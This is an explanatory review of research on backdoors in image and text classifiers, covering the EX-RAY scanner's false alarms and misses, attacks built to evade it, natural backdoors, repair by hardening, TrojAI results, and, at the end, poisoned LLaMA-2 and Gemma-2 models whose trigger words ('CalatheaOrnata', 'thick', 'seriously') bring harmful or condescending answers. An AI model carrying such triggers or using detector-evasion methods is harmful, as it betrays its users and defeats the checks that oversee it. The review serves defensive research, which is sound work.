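The first failure was a clean model that EX-RAY reported as trojaned. The victim and target signs were so alike that even their central symbols looked similar. When two classes are that close, almost any small disturbance can push an image from one to the other. ABS found such a disturbance, and it didn't resemble the real difference between the signs. The two masks therefore overlapped too little, and EX-RAY classified the trigger as injected. This is a problem because similar classes are the main source of the false alarms that EX-RAY is supposed to remove. It can recognize a trigger as natural when the trigger imitates the target's symbol, but not when a small, unrelated change is enough to switch the class.

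The second is a trojaned model that EX-RAY cleared. One of the most obvious differences between its victim and target signs was border colour, red on one and white on the other. The attacker's trigger was a red polygon. It activated many of the features that the model already used to tell the signs apart, so EX-RAY classed it as natural. Nobody had designed this trigger to escape detection. Traffic signs have few colours, so a randomly chosen polygon will sometimes match a colour that the model uses to tell two signs apart.

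Liu and colleagues do not say how many errors these two causes explain. On the round 2 polygons alone, there were 19 remaining false alarms and 56 lost detections.

### Attacks designed against EX-RAY

An attacker can deliberately make a trigger match the target class, as natural triggers do by accident. Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with triggers made of features of the target class, in four sizes. They trojaned 10 models with each trigger and added 20 clean ones. EX-RAY caught all 10 trojaned models at each of the two smallest sizes, eight at the next size and five at the largest, which covered about a fifth of the picture. It wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models at every size.

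The EX-RAY paper argues in response that the largest trigger barely needs a backdoor. It already made clean models assign 70% of images to the target class, so using it is almost the same as pasting in a picture of the target. That is a reasonable point, but an attacker may want a trigger that works nearly every time, and planting a backdoor could raise its success rate to that level. EX-RAY also began to miss backdoored models at the second-largest trigger size, where the trigger worked on clean models only 63% of the time. The question of whether anyone can distinguish such a trigger from an ordinary feature comes up again in later work.

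Another attack changed the model instead of the trigger, by training it to process triggered images much as it processes real images of the target class. EX-RAY still caught the trojaned model, but it flagged more clean models as the attack got stronger, up to 65%. The strongest usable version reduced the model's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 82%, and Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone would use such a model. But with a weaker version that left accuracy at 86%, EX-RAY already flagged 35% of the clean models, and a user with no untampered copy for comparison might not notice a three-point drop.

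The last attack used triggers that the model classifies as a third class, but whose internal features resemble those of the target class. EX-RAY was tested on 20 trojaned models at each trigger size. Its detection rate fell from 100% with the smallest trigger to 65% with the largest, while false alarms stayed at 10%. Liu and colleagues again object that the largest trigger covers much of the picture, but EX-RAY also missed a quarter of the trojaned models with the second-largest trigger.

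## What later work found about natural backdoors

Liu and colleagues called natural backdoors inevitable and hard to fix, and ran a small repair experiment to support the second claim. They used a scanner to recover triggers from five clean and five trojaned CIFAR-10 models. They stamped these triggers on images of the victim class and trained the models further to make them unlearn the link between trigger and target class. Every model had the same limit on how much accuracy it could lose during repair. After a successful repair, a scanner should need a much larger trigger to cause the same mistake.

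The repair increased the average size of injected triggers from 19 to 97, but that of natural triggers only from 25.8 to 60.2. It also reduced accuracy more in clean models than in trojaned ones (2.8 percentage points against 1.0). In one trojaned model, the injected trigger that turned cars into airplanes grew from 21 to 106, above the average for all pairs of classes in that model. In one clean model, the natural trigger that turned cats into dogs grew from 24 to 59, which was still among the smallest in that model.

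Liu and colleagues offered these results only as initial insights. They warned that trigger size may be a poor measure of repair for more complex backdoors. The experiment covered only ten models and one repair method, so it can't show that natural backdoors resist repair in general.

### Natural backdoors as a way to attack

All six EX-RAY authors later joined a larger study of what an attacker could do with a model nobody had tampered with. The early version, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used the term "natural backdoors". The final version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), appeared at a security conference and changed the term to "inherent backdoors".

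Their definition ignores where a backdoor came from. A model has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and a single trigger sends most images of the victim class to the target class, while a person looking at the altered images would still classify them correctly. A computer can't check the last condition, so Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on how far the trigger may change the image. The search looks for a trigger that minimizes

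ℓ(y, f(s(x))) + λ · k · (d / B)^b

Here s(x) is the image with the trigger, and ℓ is again large when the model's output is not y. d is the distance between the original and altered images, and B is its limit. λ, k and b are constants. Because b is greater than 1, the penalty rises steeply as d approaches B.

This resembles the Neural Cleanse search, but s can be more than a fixed patch. The pattern and its position may depend on the image, or the trigger may change the style of the whole picture. The distance can be the number of changed pixels, the total change, the largest change to any pixel, or the difference in style features. Tao and colleagues used these options to search for natural versions of 11 published attacks on image models. They counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the triggers in the corresponding planted attack.

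They applied the search to 54 models from public sources: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 14 text classifiers. (The 2022 version gives the total as 56, but its breakdown also adds up to 54.) Every model had at least one natural backdoor, and the search found 315 in all. On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and a third scanner, Pixel, found 65, all of them patches.

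One of the patches works on a VGG16 model from the official PyTorch website. It covers 0.9% of the picture, about 22×22 pixels, and makes the model give the same wrong answer for 93.82% of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The junco patch in the EX-RAY paper was slightly larger and had been shown to work only on pictures of hummingbirds. A planted trigger that Tao and colleagues use for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture.

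The text classifiers had similar weaknesses. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews made one sentiment model misclassify 90% of the test examples in two collections, labeling positive reviews as negative. One of the collections comes from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which may explain the effect. Tao and colleagues found triggers of at most 10 words for all 14 text models, with success rates above 80% in most cases.

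The total of 315 depends heavily on what counts as a backdoor. For the composite attack, the search was allowed to replace half of the image, and the resulting triggers worked on an average of 99.95% of CIFAR-10 images, which Tao and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising. A person might also be unsure how to label a picture that is half airplane, so it is doubtful that these triggers meet the definition's last condition. Natural versions of an attack that slightly warps the picture worked only 31.5% of the time, which Tao and colleagues count as a failure. The patches are better evidence of natural backdoors, with an average success rate of 88% on the CIFAR-10 models.

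Liu and colleagues treated a warning about a natural backdoor as a false alarm, but Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones. An attacker has to interfere with the training or the finished model to plant a backdoor, but can find a natural one with only a copy of the model and, for most of these searches, 100 to 300 images. Anyone can download a public model, so one that EX-RAY clears of sabotage is still open to this kind of attack.

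### Where natural backdoors come from

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, then tried them on five other models trained on the same data. Most still succeeded more than 70% of the time. In another test, they trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the training images. The triggers from all three consisted mostly of blue pixels, and each worked on the other two models 81–96% of the time.

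The training settings mattered less. Smaller batches, for example, cut the success of existing triggers by around 20%, but the triggers still worked on about half of the images or more. This shows only that the old triggers became less effective, since a new search on the retrained model might have found better ones.

In a comparison directly relevant to EX-RAY, Tao and colleagues searched a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 for a trigger that makes the model classify dogs as cats. The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, and it worked on 80.4% of images on the transformer and 72.4% on the ResNet. The ResNet's trigger looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer.

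EX-RAY assumes that a natural trigger uses the features that separate the two classes. The transformer's trigger fits that assumption, but the ResNet's may not. If the ResNet's trigger works through unrelated features, EX-RAY would wrongly report a clean model as trojaned, as it did with the two nearly identical traffic signs. But a trigger that looks random to a person can still activate the features that separate the classes, as happened in EX-RAY's face recognition test. Comparing the masks would show whether the ResNet's trigger does this, but Tao and colleagues did not report such a test.

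Another of their experiments favours EX-RAY's assumption. Fine-pruning repairs a model by removing neurons with low activation on clean images and then briefly retraining it. The method suits planted backdoors, which can depend on neurons that clean images hardly activate. Fine-pruning barely weakened the natural patch triggers, which suggests that they work through features the model needs for its normal task.

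### How far hardening helps

Model hardening is a more demanding repair than the unlearning that Liu and colleagues tried. The defender generates new triggers throughout retraining and trains the model to resist them. Tao and colleagues hardened one CIFAR-10 model in two ways, with patches or with style changes. The table shows how often natural triggers still worked.

| Type of trigger | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with style changes |
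|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Patch that moves and varies | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Sunrise style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |

Hardening with patches made patch triggers much less effective and lowered accuracy by two points, so some natural backdoors are easier to repair than the 2021 experiment suggested. But it did little against style triggers, and neither version of hardening helped against composite ones. The 2022 version of the paper said that hardening could remove the backdoors in the study, while the 2024 version says only that it might remove them "to some extent", which fits the table better.

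Adversarial training was less attractive. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models trained this way at different strengths. Only the most strongly trained model had a natural patch larger than the size limit, and it classified 56.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.8% for a normal model.

### When a planted trigger is a natural feature

EX-RAY also depends on planted triggers being distinguishable in principle from natural features. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They study a different task, finding poisoned examples in a training set, but their argument applies more widely.

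Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. In classical statistics, this works because the analyst knows something about the distribution of the clean data, for instance that it is roughly bell-shaped. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed, so a rare pattern in a set of images could come from an attacker or occur naturally.

Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate this with two examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in the training set without changing the labels. The resulting images were at least somewhat realistic, and the trained model leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In the other, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make the model answer "tennis ball" because of what the images in that class look like. They say the ball is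 a backdoor trigger by most definitions.

Their own method assumes that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let G(k) be the model's average performance on images with the feature when exactly k of its training images had it. The strength of the feature is then

G(k + 1) − G(k)

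or how much one more example helps. An attacker wants a few poisoned images to have a large effect, so a good trigger should be strong. To show how this works, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They could then compare models that had seen different numbers of red squares. Their detection method uses a cheaper approximation and removes the training images that contain the strongest feature.

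If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, the method will pick the natural feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the natural feature would then be the better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to pick the planted one. In effect, they give up on determining who put the feature there.

EX-RAY cannot easily do without the distinction between injected and natural backdoors, since its purpose is to tell them apart. It has some of the information that Khaddaj and colleagues say is necessary, because it uses clean examples of both classes and assumes that attackers use features other than those that distinguish the two classes. EX-RAY would probably give the right answer for the tennis ball, because that trigger consists of features of the target class. It would probably also flag the hat, since hats do not normally distinguish cats from other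 animals.

Training on untampered data could produce the same model as training on tampered data if, for example, a photographer had happened to take many pictures of cats in hats. EX-RAY would have to give the same result for both models. It can determine whether a trigger is foreign to the ordinary difference between two classes, which is good evidence of the trigger's origin but not proof. Conversely, an attacker can build a trigger from features of the target class, and this attack has already caused EX-RAY to miss trojaned models.

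### Later scanners and their assumptions

Other scanners from the TrojAI programme also try to separate a backdoor from the features a model normally uses. Reese and colleagues describe two from the Purdue-led team. FeatureRE assumes that backdoor features lie in a direction at right angles to the benign ones in the model's internal feature space, and searches for triggers that produce such features. Its detection accuracy was 93% in its developers' tests. UNICORN searches jointly for the trigger and the kind of change it makes, whether to pixels, style or frequencies, under constraints that keep the activations affected by the backdoor apart from the rest. Its recovered triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average, but that figure does not measure its false alarm rate on clean models.

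Both methods build the separation into the search, whereas EX-RAY checks it afterwards. They still depend on the planted trigger using different features from those that matter for ordinary images, so cats in hats or a trigger made from the target class could cause similar problems. Reese and colleagues' account of the two scanners includes no new test of EX-RAY, and Berta and colleagues' test of EX-RAY used backdoors without a trigger pattern.

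Attackers can also make planted triggers harder for trigger inversion to find. Gradient descent finds these triggers easily because a trojaned model's output tends to change slowly around inputs that contain the trigger, which gives the search a larger region to find. An attack called GRASP makes the output change more sharply there, so the search tends to miss the trigger and EX-RAY can't examine it.

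### Natural trojans in the TrojAI models

The TrojAI final report, published in January 2026, looks at natural backdoors across the whole programme. Reese and colleagues began by taking each team's best entry in a round and identifying the clean models that at least half of these entries misclassified. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most rounds, but only two of 72 (3%) in Round 2.

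The 3% measures something different from Liu and colleagues' estimate that up to 40% of the clean models in round 2 had natural backdoors. The 40% refers to models with triggers that a scanner can find, while the 3% counts clean models, from a separate test set, that half of the best detectors still misclassified after the teams' filtering. A model can easily have a natural trigger without causing a false alarm in most detectors.

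The clean models that detectors misclassified often had stronger adversarial training than other clean models in the same round. Reese and colleagues suggest that adversarial training, which IARPA had introduced partly to suppress natural triggers, can also make clean models harder to classify correctly. In round 5, which used text, half of the 36 misclassified models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of the round's 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and the analysis can't show what caused the errors.

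In a more direct test, Reese and colleagues optimized patches of several sizes against clean and trojaned traffic sign models from round 11, placing the patches either on the sign or in the background. The patches had to keep working after the image went through the processing used on the training data, such as added rain or fog. Large patches were often very effective on both kinds of model, since they could act as the main sign in the picture.

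Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers most closely, did better on some of the trojaned models, but many of the successful patches were rediscoveries of the attacker's trigger. Once Reese and colleagues set those aside, clean and trojaned models looked much the same. No remaining small patch on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores, though a less reliable trigger could still be a risk in practice.

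This gap between natural and planted triggers does not hold for all models, since Tao and colleagues' VGG16 patch had a success rate far above 80%. They also tried several target classes and reported the most successful triggers. The round 11 models had varying amounts of adversarial training, and their patches had to survive weather effects.

Reese and colleagues then tried to measure natural weaknesses without searching for a trigger at all. Their example is a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could exploit this by building a pitch on a base. To find such associations, they compare a model's error rates within one class when some irrelevant property of the image changes:

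S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates with and without the property, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate for both groups combined. A score far from zero means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

They applied this to a vision transformer that classifies satellite images with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. with all the others. They tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, which exaggerates the result, although that alone would hardly explain a score of −14.3. Pictures from different hours may also come from different places. Reese and colleagues call the work exploratory and have not yet tested whether models with extreme scores cause more false alarms.

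### Accidental triggers in language models

In a large language model, a natural trojan would be a phrase or pattern in ordinary training text that happens to set off harmful behaviour. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of this. The sentiment models that Tao and colleagues tested choose between a few fixed labels, so a scanner can try each label as the target. A large language model can produce almost any text, so the wrong answer to look for may be unknown. The number of possible triggers is also enormous. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for such models, even though trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

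Reese and colleagues' chapter on natural trojans in language models examines deliberately poisoned models. One is a version of LLaMA-2 that gives harmful answers when a prompt ends with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The others are two versions of Gemma-2 that give condescending answers when the prompt contains "thick" or "seriously". Reese and colleagues measured the models' attention to each word, meaning how strongly that word influences the processing of later words, and compared the poisoned Gemma-2 models with a clean one. These measurements may help explain how an existing trigger works, but they can't show how often ordinary training produces one by accident.
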